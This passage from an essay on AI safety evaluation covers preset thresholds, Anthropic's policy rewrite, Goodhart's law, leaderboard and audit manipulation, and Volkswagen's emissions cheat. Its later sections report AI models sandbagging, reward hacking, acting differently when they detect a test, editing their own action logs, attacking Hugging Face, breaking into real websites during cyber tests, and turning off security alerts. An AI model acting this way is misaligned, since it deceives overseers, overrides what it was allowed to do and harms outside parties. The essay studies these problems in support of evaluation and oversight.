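One response to these problems is to choose the criteria and pass marks before anyone knows whom they will favour. Hong and colleagues did this by registering their main outcome before the trial began. They still had to change some rules. For example, they had given participants too little DNA to reach the target for virus production, so they lowered the target to a fifth of its original level. They also replaced their planned statistical test, which was unsuitable for so few successes. But they made both changes before they knew which participants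 had used AI, so they could not have chosen the changes to help one group.

AI evaluators could borrow this method. For example, reviewers could decide which of a model's attempts count as cheating before anyone calculates the time horizon. A developer would then find it harder to argue for the definition that gave the most convenient score.

Fixing the baseline in advance also helps. In May 2025, Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons used the online resources of 2023 as its baseline, and OpenAI's used the tools of 2021. A company that compared each new model with the latest tools could miss a large increase in danger. If each of five successive models made novices 1.2 times as likely to succeed as the model before, no single release would look alarming, but together they would raise the success rate by a factor of 2.5. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that a baseline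 tied to one year may become too rigid as the world changes.

A preset rule prevents people from choosing a convenient interpretation afterwards, but if the test is poor, the rule can still give a clear verdict that nobody should rely on. METR already had a rule that counted cheating as failure. A regulator who had adopted that rule in advance would have had an official score of 11.3 hours, even though METR itself did not trust the number.

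A better rule would also say what happens if the evidence is inconclusive. Anthropic did something like this when it could not tell whether a model had crossed one of its thresholds and applied the stricter safeguards anyway (Anthropic, 2026). This works well if the safeguards are affordable. If the required response is to stop development, a company has much more reason to insist that the model has not crossed the threshold or that the threshold is wrong.

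### Loose standards and Anthropic's new policy

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues for adopting rough standards early and improving them quickly. He thinks risk management as rigorous as that of mature industries could take decades to develop. Some questions about future AI may have no well-tested answer until systems that pose the danger already exist. Companies can start with "if-then commitments", which are promises to take certain precautions if a model reaches a certain ability. Karnofsky compares these to an early version of a product, which a company releases and then improves as it finds faults. He suggests that critics focus less on gaps in the first version and more on how often companies revise it and whether they resolve the open questions.

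Anthropic has since tried this approach in its policy. The first version, from September 2023, set thresholds for dangerous abilities and the safeguards each would require, and committed the company to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to pause. It reported that its preset thresholds were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results were not enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic had also supported a large laboratory trial, but found the results ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

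The thresholds for automated research changed too. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for AI research, which was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher, but that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The staff survey that METR criticised had asked about roughly the same ability. Two weeks later, the new policy removed this threshold and kept only a much higher one, which a model would reach if it let the industry make two years of progress in one. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic also stopped promising the written case for safety that the lower threshold would have triggered. A model that could replace an entry-level researcher would therefore have required that written case in early February but not in March, even with the same test results.

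Anthropic justified the rewrite by arguing that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could have seriously harmed the company. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised regular reports on the overall risk. The commitment to pause had never been unconditional, because a clause in the old policy let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without similar ones.

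According to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders nevertheless believe that Anthropic broke its commitments. Williams and Freund came to view the new policy more favourably as they studied it, but they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had argued for quick revision from the start, and the policy's new form reflects his views.

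The episode supports Karnofsky's view that early thresholds will contain mistakes. A company that kept a threshold its tests could not assess would be pretending to have a precise standard. But Anthropic loosened its obligations just as its models were nearing the old limits. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company in this position has learned that its standard was badly designed or has found it inconvenient.

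Anthropic publishes its old policies and explains its revisions, so readers can at least see what changed. By July 2026, it had revised the policy four more times. A company could make such changes easier to judge by continuing to report, for about a year, whether each new model would have crossed the old thresholds and what the old policy would have required. It could also let an outside body approve any change that weakens a commitment. A legal standard would take the decision away from the company, but legislators would still have to decide how much uplift is acceptable and who must prove it.

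## Whether developers can shape the evidence in their favour

A developer has considerable influence over the evidence that it meets a standard, even when someone else sets the standard. It usually picks the tests, runs them, decides which results to publish and words the claim that customers read. The overall impression can be wrong even if every number it publishes is correct. Some of the ways this happens are fraudulent, but most can occur in a company where everyone is honest.

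### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once people use them "for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). Keith Hoskin later reworded the idea and Marilyn Strathern popularised it, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). Goodhart's law is now usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

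*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the sum of the real goal and an error. If real safety and the error follow bell curves with the same spread, a model that scores 20 points above average will typically owe about 10 of those points to real safety and 10 to error. Choosing the top scorer still tends to favour safer models, though they are less safe than their scores suggest. But if extreme values are much more common for the error than for real safety, a higher score can go with lower real safety among the very highest scorers.

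*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises four mechanisms that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant identified behind Goodhart's law. Suppose a company wants a safe and useful model, and rewards its staff for how many of 200 dangerous prompts the model refuses. The highest-scoring version may owe part of its score to luck (regressional). A version that refuses almost everything gets full marks but also turns away a nurse who asks about overdoses (extremal). If the grading program treats a warning as a sign of refusal, staff can raise the score by adding warnings to answers that are still dangerous (causal). Someone could also obtain the 200 prompts and block only those (adversarial), which is the only one of the four mechanisms that requires an intention to mislead.

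### Accurate statements that mislead

A developer that ran 12 cyber tests can describe only the eight that went well. Staufer and colleagues warn that even rigorous tests can mislead readers if a company reports them selectively. Selective reporting can happen without dishonesty. Engineers who get a worrying result look for a fault in the test, often find one, and drop the test. They are less likely to look for faults in a test with a reassuring result, although that test may have just as many.

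A test can be too narrow to support the claim based on it. A company might give its model one hour and no internet access, find that it cannot break into a network, and announce that the model "showed no serious hacking ability in our tests". The company might have set these limits to stay within a budget, meet a deadline or hide something, but the announcement would mislead readers in any of these cases.

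The tested model can differ from the one on sale for innocent reasons, because developers keep updating their products after testing. But a developer can also cheat by knowingly submitting a safer model to the testers or by programming a product to behave differently for an auditor. Outsiders can often correct the evidence without knowing a company's motives, but they need stronger checks against deliberate cheating because a cheat will adapt to weak ones.

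Vague wording can come from a lawyer who removed a specific promise or from a researcher who wrote in a hurry. Two papers from workshops at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tried to measure how well outsiders can check what developers publish. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* took 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers and used six criteria to judge whether a reader could verify each one from the information released with it. Only 21% of the claims, or about 13, were directly verifiable. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure and lack of access to the test conditions.

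In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule graded 412 claims on a three-point scale. The claims came from 68 model cards (documents that describe a model) on the website Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a project that compares language models.

| | Well supported | In between | Unsubstantiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 38.1% | 41.8% | 20.1% |
| Safety claims | 26.3% | 45.6% | 28.1% |

Neither paper shows that the remaining claims are false, and the two main percentages measure different things. Chaudhury's sample of 61 claims is also small, so even if it were random, the true share of verifiable claims could be from about 13% to 33%. Mahule's sample is larger, but it comes from Hugging Face, which hosts models from developers of every size, so it is weaker evidence about frontier developers. Still, a claim such as "The model we sell today passed our cyber tests before release"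 would probably do badly under either method, since it doesn't name the tests or the pass mark.

### Publishing the best run

Test scores vary by chance, so a company that runs a test several times and publishes only the best score will exaggerate how well its model performs. If ten runs differ only by random error that follows a bell curve, the best score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean.

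Suppose a company has ten versions of a model that would each refuse 80% of dangerous prompts in the long run. On one test, their scores have a standard deviation of 4 points. The best score will average about 86%. If the pass mark is 85%, a single version has an 11% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the ten passes is about 67%. Testing the top-scoring version again on new prompts would remove this advantage, because its expected score is still 80%. On a test of dangerous abilities, the company would gain in the same way by publishing the lowest score.

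Developers often finish a project with several candidate versions and must choose one, so they can benefit from this bias without planning to. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined how the bias affected Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The study combined records of 2 million such contests with data on 243 models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025.

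"The Leaderboard Illusion" (2025) found that Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by users' votes, let a few companies test many versions of their models privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions for the main leaderboard in March 2025, just before it released its Llama 4 models, and 16 more for a separate leaderboard of models that interpret images. Chatbot Arena also did not guarantee that the version on its leaderboard was the one available to the public.

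Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of Meta's private versions, so they could not measure how much Meta gained. Instead, as an experiment, they submitted the same model twice without telling the website. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance easily explains the gap, but a company that could withdraw the lower score would have looked better without having a better model. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

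The size of the effect is less clear. The paper reports in one place that testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points in a simulation, and in another that testing 20 raised it by about 50. Many of its authors work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise, though they disclose this. But the direction of the bias follows from the mathematics, regardless of who did the study.

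"The Leaderboard Illusion" showed that training can raise a model's score without improving the model more generally. Increasing the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training from none to 70% raised its win rate on a test with similar prompts from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. A developer that trained on such data simply to please its users might end up with the same inflated score.

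Chatbot Arena measures which answers people prefer, not whether models are safe. But a safety test that let developers make private attempts and withdraw scores would have the same bias, and a company whose launch depended on the result would have more reason to exploit it.

### Audits that a company can recognise

A company can treat an auditor differently from its customers if she identifies herself. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) gives an example that Reuters reported in 2025. Meta has a public, searchable library of its advertisements. When Japanese regulators used it to investigate scams, Meta monitored the keywords and celebrity names they searched for, repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scams it found. This made its services look freer of scams than they were.

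A company may need to change very few answers to pass an audit. Suppose an auditor sends 400 loan applications, 200 from each of two groups, to a system that decides which to approve. If the gap between the groups' approval rates is one percentage point over the limit, Godinot and colleagues' calculation shows that the company can pass by changing two answers. To detect such changes, the auditor could include some applications for which she already knows the system's usual decision, perhaps because she submitted them earlier as an ordinary customer. But if she includes 20 of these, the chance that the company changes its answer to at least one of them is about 10%.

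The proposed solution is to make the company answer far more questions than the auditor will check, and commit to those answers before the audit. A cryptographic method called private information retrieval then lets the auditor read selected answers without revealing which ones. Since the company doesn't know which answers will count, it can cheat only by falsifying enough of them to pass on almost any selection.

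Suppose the limit is a gap of 10 points, the true gap is 11, and the system approves about half of all applications. In a random selection of 400, chance alone gives the gap a standard deviation of about 5 points. The company would have to reduce the overall gap to about 2 points to have roughly a 95% chance of passing. It would need to falsify about 4.6% of all its answers, compared with 0.5% when it knew which ones counted. The chance that the auditor would detect this using its 20 known applications would rise from 10% to about 60%.

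Auditors also have to keep their expectations secret. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditor with expectations about how an honest company might answer. A company that knows these expectations can always pick answers that look both fair and honest, provided such answers exist. A private set of examples with known correct answers limits how much unfairness the company can hide, though some can still go undetected. According to the paper, regulators currently have to announce their audits in advance, which gives companies time to prepare.

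A company could answer an auditor's questions honestly and then change its model, as long as the new model gave the same answers to those questions in case she repeated them. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that if a model is flexible enough to fit any data, no method of choosing questions protects against this better than choosing them at random. With such a model, the auditor can't infer anything from one answer about how the changed model would answer a different question. They conclude that regulators need deeper access than a customer has.

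These proofs cover audits that look for unfair treatment by systems that make yes-or-no decisions. A chatbot's long answers are harder to compare, and an auditor looking for a dangerous ability may care more about a single answer than about an average. But a company that knows which questions come from the auditor has the same opportunity to cheat in either kind of audit.

### How Volkswagen passed its emissions tests

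On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Miles Brundage describes the difficulty of protecting safety evaluations from deception as the "Volkswagen problem", named after the company that cheated on legally required tests for years (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026).

American regulators measured a car's emissions in a laboratory, where it ran on rollers and followed a published schedule of speeds. In 2006 Volkswagen began designing a diesel engine for the American market. Its engineers realised that they could not meet the new limit on nitrogen oxides, which are polluting gases, and also attract enough buyers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, they wrote software that recognised the published schedule. The software used the emissions controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where the car emitted up to 40 times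 the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 cars with such software in the United States.

Volkswagen later made the software better at recognising tests. Parts in some cars had begun to fail around 2012, and the engineers suspected that running in test mode put too much stress on the exhaust system. In 2014 they changed the software so that a car started in road mode and switched to test mode only when it detected a test. They also made it check the steering wheel's angle, because a car tested on rollers doesn't need to be steered. Volkswagen told regulators and customers that the update would make the cars more durable and improve their emissions.

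The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, exposed the problem when it paid West Virginia University to measure three European diesel cars on American roads. The university's emissions centre received about $69,000 and says that "serendipity played a major role" (CAFEE, 2019). The researchers fitted each car with portable instruments, a scaled-down version of laboratory equipment (WVU Today, *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, 2015). They then drove the cars on motorways, in cities and through hills in California (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014).

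| Car | NOx on the road, compared with the legal limit | Official laboratory test |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times | Below the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times | Below the limit |
| BMW X5 | At or below the limit, except about 10 times in hills | Not part of the laboratory comparison |

Thompson and colleagues had checked all three cars for faults and found none. They also started the road tests with warm engines, which usually emit less NOx than the cold engines at the start of the laboratory test. These precautions ruled out some innocent explanations, but the researchers warned against generalising from three cars.

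California's Air Resources Board then tested the cars itself and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. For more than 18 months, Volkswagen's staff blamed technical problems that they knew were not the main cause. The company admitted to using cheating software on 3 September 2015, according to a letter from the board, CARB (2015). In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies, and a court ordered it to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty (U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*).

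The road test succeeded because the software detected tests by their published schedule, which ordinary driving did not follow. The researchers could also measure exactly what the law limited, in the same units as in the laboratory, and compare the results for the same car. They did not need access to Volkswagen's software. Other researchers later obtained copies of it from Volkswagen's maintenance website and car enthusiasts' forums (*Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing* (2022)), after the road results had given people a reason to look for a trick.

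A fairly small change to a published test can sometimes expose a product tuned to pass it. In *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), researchers drove a car through a standard European emissions test but varied its speed by up to 14 km/h from the schedule. It emitted 3.24 times as much NOx as in the standard test. A different variation produced no such jump, so regulators would need to try several. After the Volkswagen emissions scandal, California's regulator added new screening tests to the standard ones. Volkswagen also had to agree to test its cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed its cheating.

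An AI developer could copy Volkswagen's scheme by recognising an evaluator's account or usual questions and sending those requests to a more cautious model. Evaluators can respond by using ordinary customer accounts and questions the company has not seen. This works well for checking what a model refuses, because any customer can observe a refusal. It doesn't work for a model used only inside the company, or for an ability hidden by the public product's safeguards, because outsiders can't observe these as they could measure a car's exhaust.

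### Matching the remedy to the trick

| What the developer does | Main remedy | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses favourable tests or trains for known ones | Secret tests chosen by outsiders | The outsiders may choose badly, or the developer may guess the questions |
| Publishes only the best run | Registration of all runs in advance | The developer may rehearse privately first |
| Tests one version and sells another | Identity checks on the model, its filters and its instructions | The developer may change a part that the check does not cover |
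| Narrows the scope or uses vague wording | A required list of dangers and details to report | The list may omit a danger |
| Treats auditors differently | Tests through ordinary accounts, or hidden audit questions | The developer may still recognise the auditor |
| Leaves out bad records | Random sampling from a complete log | The sample may miss rare problems |
| Conceals a deliberate scheme | Protection for whistleblowers | Staff may be too loyal or frightened to speak |

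To register a safety test, a developer would state in advance which versions it will test, how many times, and what score counts as a pass. It would then have to publish every result, or explain why it abandoned a test. Singh and colleagues propose similar rules for Chatbot Arena. They want the website to publish every score permanently and to limit how many private versions a company can test at once, for example to three. A limit reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, since the highest-scoring of three equally good versions will on average score about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean.

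Random sampling lets an auditor check a large archive by reading a small part of it. If 1% of the records are bad, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. These chances are almost the same whether the archive holds ten thousand records or a million. But if the auditor fails to recognise half of the bad records she reads, her chance of finding one in a sample of 300 falls to 78%. To have a 95% chance of including a problem that affects one record in 10,000, she would need a sample of about 30,000.

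An auditor's sample of records is unreliable if the company chooses the records or deletes unfavourable ones first. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice for destroying documents about its emissions cheating. If a company publishes hashes of its log, auditors can detect later deletions, but not events the company never recorded.

Whistleblowers can report what a company kept out of its records. The U.S. Department of Justice describes how a Volkswagen manager allowed the diesel project's cheating software to go ahead after a meeting at which staff disagreed about the project's direction. If an employee had told regulators then, they could have stopped the scheme before hundreds of thousands of cars were on the road. Laws that protect whistleblowers, as California's SB 53 does for AI, make employees more likely to report.

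A whistleblower has to know that something is wrong. Engineers who sincerely but mistakenly believe that every worrying test was faulty have no misconduct to report. Requiring their company to publish the discarded results and its reasons for discarding them would give outsiders a better chance of finding the mistake.

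## Whether AI models can distort the tests they are given

Unlike a boiler or a balance sheet, an AI model may be able to tell from its instructions and surroundings that it is being tested, and may then behave differently. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise an emissions test, but a model can learn to recognise tests during training even if nobody at the company intends it. An honest developer can therefore publish misleading results without knowing it.

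### Awareness, sandbagging and exploited scorers

A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would anywhere else, so evaluation awareness does not by itself distort the result. But a model that recognised a cyber test might refuse hacking requests that it would accept from a customer. The claim "The model we sell today passed our cyber tests before release" would then be true, but the model would be less cautious with customers than it was in the tests.

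A model that can break into a network might sandbag by deliberately submitting an attack designed to fail, and so pass a test meant to show that it lacks the ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) points out that developers could cause sandbagging by accident, for example through a botched attempt to remove a dangerous ability. A dishonest developer could also train a model to do it.

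A model can also get credit without doing the task by exploiting the scorer, the program or person that grades its work, which researchers call reward hacking. According to OpenAI, METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking. The same problem left METR with three very different scores for GPT-5.6 Sol. An inflated score on a test of dangerous abilities makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which is a safer mistake than the false pass it produces on a test of whether the model follows security rules.

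Sandbagging most weakens claims that a model lacks an ability. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can carry out a serious cyberattack, and her test would reveal this ability 90% of the time. If the model fails the test, the chance that it has the ability drops to about 9%. But if there is a 20% chance that a model with the ability would hide it, the chance drops only to about 22%. Failing a second, equally accurate test would lower the 9% to about 1% but the 22% only to about 17%, because a model that hid its ability once would probably hide it again.

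### How often models notice a test

Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. This count can be too low. Anthropic acknowledges in its report on Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, that the model can often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. According to Ivanov in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave strong evaluation awareness as a reason it could not properly assess Opus 4.6.

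Awareness of being tested can also affect how a model behaves. Anthropic examined this in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by suppressing internal signals that represented ideas such as "fake or suspicious content". Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research writes in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that the model then mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more. Some of its good behaviour in the ordinary tests therefore probably depended on recognising that they were tests.

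Apollo later tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately underperform. It led the model to believe that high scores might cause its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. GPT-5.5 still scored between 99.6% and 100%, showing almost no sign of sandbagging. But in 52% of the samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected its alignment was being tested. It found no such signs in the versions used for comparison. A model that suspects a test of its honesty has a reason to answer honestly, so the high scores are less reassuring.

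Anthropic now also looks inside the model for awareness of being tested. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal signals reviewed each record of an automated audit, and a judge scored how clearly the model's awareness had influenced what it did. The judge connected awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of the records, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of whether these choices made the model look better or worse. Without such an estimate, readers can't correct the audit's results for the effect of awareness.

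In an outside experiment on a related model, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut, and in some runs added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

| Model | Took the shortcut without the added line | Took the shortcut with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

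This was a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a public programming task with a flawed scorer, although it had avoided nearly all the deliberate traps in another set of tests. A low cheating rate may therefore show only that a model recognises traps. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the security company Gray Swan found reward hacking rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Fable 5.2 at 4.1%. Differences that large probably reflect real differences in behaviour, but the rates alone cannot show whether a model avoids cheating generally or only when it suspects a trap.

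Awareness of being tested can also make a model look less safe than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations in real use. The test measured whether an agent (a model that carries out long tasks with tools) heeds warnings it comes across. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

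The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to have affected their performance more than noticing that they were being tested. When the models correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, they succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they mistook the warnings for planted instructions and ignored them. Hsu and Arnesen then found that telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right purpose raised its score substantially and telling it the wrong one lowered it substantially. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately, and six models are too few to establish a general rule.

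The two experiments may be compatible, since peralice's added line told Fable 5.2 both that the test was a benchmark and what it measured. Together they suggest that evaluators cannot just subtract a fixed percentage from every safety score, but would have to work out what each model believed about each test.

The Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also detect when they are being tested, according to Neo Research findings that Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

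### Blind searches for planted flaws

Nobody knows how many real models hide goals or abilities, so researchers test their methods on models with planted flaws. In March 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them the goal. Three teams found it. They could examine the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed had little more access than a customer.

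Taylor and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, ran a harder version in late 2025. One team trained five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless. A second team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

| Phase | What the investigators could do | Time | Models classified correctly |
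|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the models' answers, try different prompts and inspect internal signals | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 |
| 2 | Also train the models on up to 16 correct examples | 80 more person-hours | 2 of 5 |

Tossing a coin for each model would give 2.5 right answers on average. In the first phase, the investigators missed one of the sandbagging models and accused all three harmless ones. Developers and regulators will stop listening to an auditor who often makes false accusations.

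Training was much better at restoring hidden abilities than at identifying the models that hid them. Training on a single correct example of a test question restored every sandbagging model to full performance. Some of the harmless models improved too, so the investigators still misjudged them. An auditor who only wants to know what a model can do can use the higher score after training without knowing why the first score was low.

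This method requires permission to train the model and a correct example of the same kind of task. Training on other tasks, or training the model not to refuse, did not work. A correct example may be hard to find for the most dangerous tasks, because few people can do them and nobody wants to write down how.

The experiment had only one team of investigators and ten models, including five from a practice round, which is too few to show how often sandbagging would escape detection in general. Planting flaws in a model resembles what a dishonest developer might do. A model that began to sandbag on its own might be easier to catch, because it might reveal its plan in its written reasoning, or harder, because it might resist the extra training. Taylor and colleagues also warn that models with passwords may be unusually easy to restore.

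### The Hugging Face attack and the scorer

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that some agents could not solve their tasks honestly because OpenAI had unintentionally given them impossible ones. These agents looked for ways to cheat and found a way to communicate with others. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated communicated this way, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

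The agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, and only secondarily to steal the answers. They wrongly expected it to check how they had reached their answers as well as whether the answers were right, so many of them looked for ways to change the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained altered passages, all of them small.

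Auditors who rely on logs to confirm that tests ran as described may be misled if the model could edit those logs. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people, but a person reading the same records could be fooled too. Developers can reduce this risk by recording an agent's actions from outside the environment it controls.

The incident also shows how a faulty test can encourage misconduct. An agent given an impossible task can pass only by cheating, so its behaviour may be weak evidence of what it would do with a fair task. But customers also give agents tasks that turn out to be impossible, and would not want them to attack another company.

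Wijk and colleagues spent six days in total at OpenAI, and the company could redact confidential information from their report. They state that they disclosed any redaction that was important to their conclusions. They did not investigate earlier incidents in training or check OpenAI's own account.

### Cyber tests that reached real systems

Outside evaluators also had accidents that summer. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents had to break into a simulated network. The institute switched off filters that block hacking and gave the agents internet access so that they could find tools as a real attacker would. It told them which networks to attack but not what they were allowed to do on the internet. According to OpenAI, the institute later identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the test, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest another company's models. In one event,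 GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left in public view. The test began on 25 July. Three days later, the institute noticed unusual data transfers and contained the activity within about an hour.

The security company Irregular meant to run its test offline and told the models they had no internet access, but a setup mistake gave them access. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the simulation. Irregular paused the tests and notified those affected. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had also halted external cyber evaluations for a time.

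In Irregular's case, a model did real damage because it mistook its situation for a test. The more common worry is that a model will behave better when it identifies its situation as a test. Evaluators also have to balance safety against realism. An isolated network protects outsiders, but a model may detect that it is artificial and may lack tools that a real attacker would have. A test connected to the internet is more realistic but can harm people who never agreed to take part.

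### What testers can do

Evaluators can examine a model's written reasoning as well as its answers. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, METR used another AI system to review the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this review and OpenAI's answers to a checklist of assumptions helped METR conclude that strategic underperformance was unlikely. But a model may act on something it never writes down, and some newer models' reasoning is harder for people to read.

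Tools that read a model's internal signals can help reveal reasoning it doesn't write down. In the sandbagging experiment, they correctly pointed to deception in one of the models, but they also raised false alarms, and the investigators had trouble deciding how far to trust them. The people or models that interpret the signals can also make mistakes. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of Anthropic's assessment, notes that the evaluators were largely from the same model family as the model being tested. If Claude models share a blind spot, they may agree with each other and all be wrong.

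More realistic tests give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method that takes real conversations from a recent model, removes details that identify users, and has the new model respond in place of the old one. This works less well for agents because the developer must also simulate their tools, and a model may detect inconsistencies in the simulated responses. Later models may also recognize tests that earlier models did not.

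A test gives stronger evidence about a model's ordinary work if the model can't tell the two apart, and testers can check how convincing their scenarios are. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models as research assistants in simulations of an AI company. They looked for sabotage of safety research and examined how well the models could distinguish tests from real use.

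Developers can also make more realistic tests than outside evaluators because they have users' conversations. OpenAI acknowledges that companies usually can't share these with outside evaluators because they are private. Evaluators who work inside the company may be able to use them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to examine how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Apollo's longer project at OpenAI includes the claim that models have not tried to subvert the company during internal use. Evaluators can check this claim only against records of that use.

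Monitoring a model in use avoids the problem of artificial tests and can also help improve those tests. After incidents with a model that worked on long tasks, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built new tests from the failures it had seen. It reports that improvements on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. But monitoring can only find misconduct after it has begun, and a model can accidentally disrupt the monitoring. Infobae describes an agent that turned off security alerts because it interpreted a user's instruction not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, as applying to the alerts.

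A model could leave a clean monitoring record because it behaved well or because it learned to avoid the monitors. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly open misbehaviour reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. If future models show much less misbehaviour, METR could become more worried, because they might have learned to hide it. METR thinks ordinary tests before release cannot rule this out, and that evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems. They would want to know, for example, whether the company had trained the model against the same monitors that now detect no misconduct.

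## Whether auditors can be independent of the companies they examine

An evaluator who wants deep access to a company's internal systems needs the company's permission and often its money. A company that dislikes one report can then choose a more agreeable evaluator. Auditors in other industries face the same pressure, and a field experiment in India measured how much this pressure distorted their reports and tested a remedy.

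### The Gujarat experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily must have an environmental audit every year. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times, measures the pollution and sends a report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tried a different system with the regulator in 2009 and 2010, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

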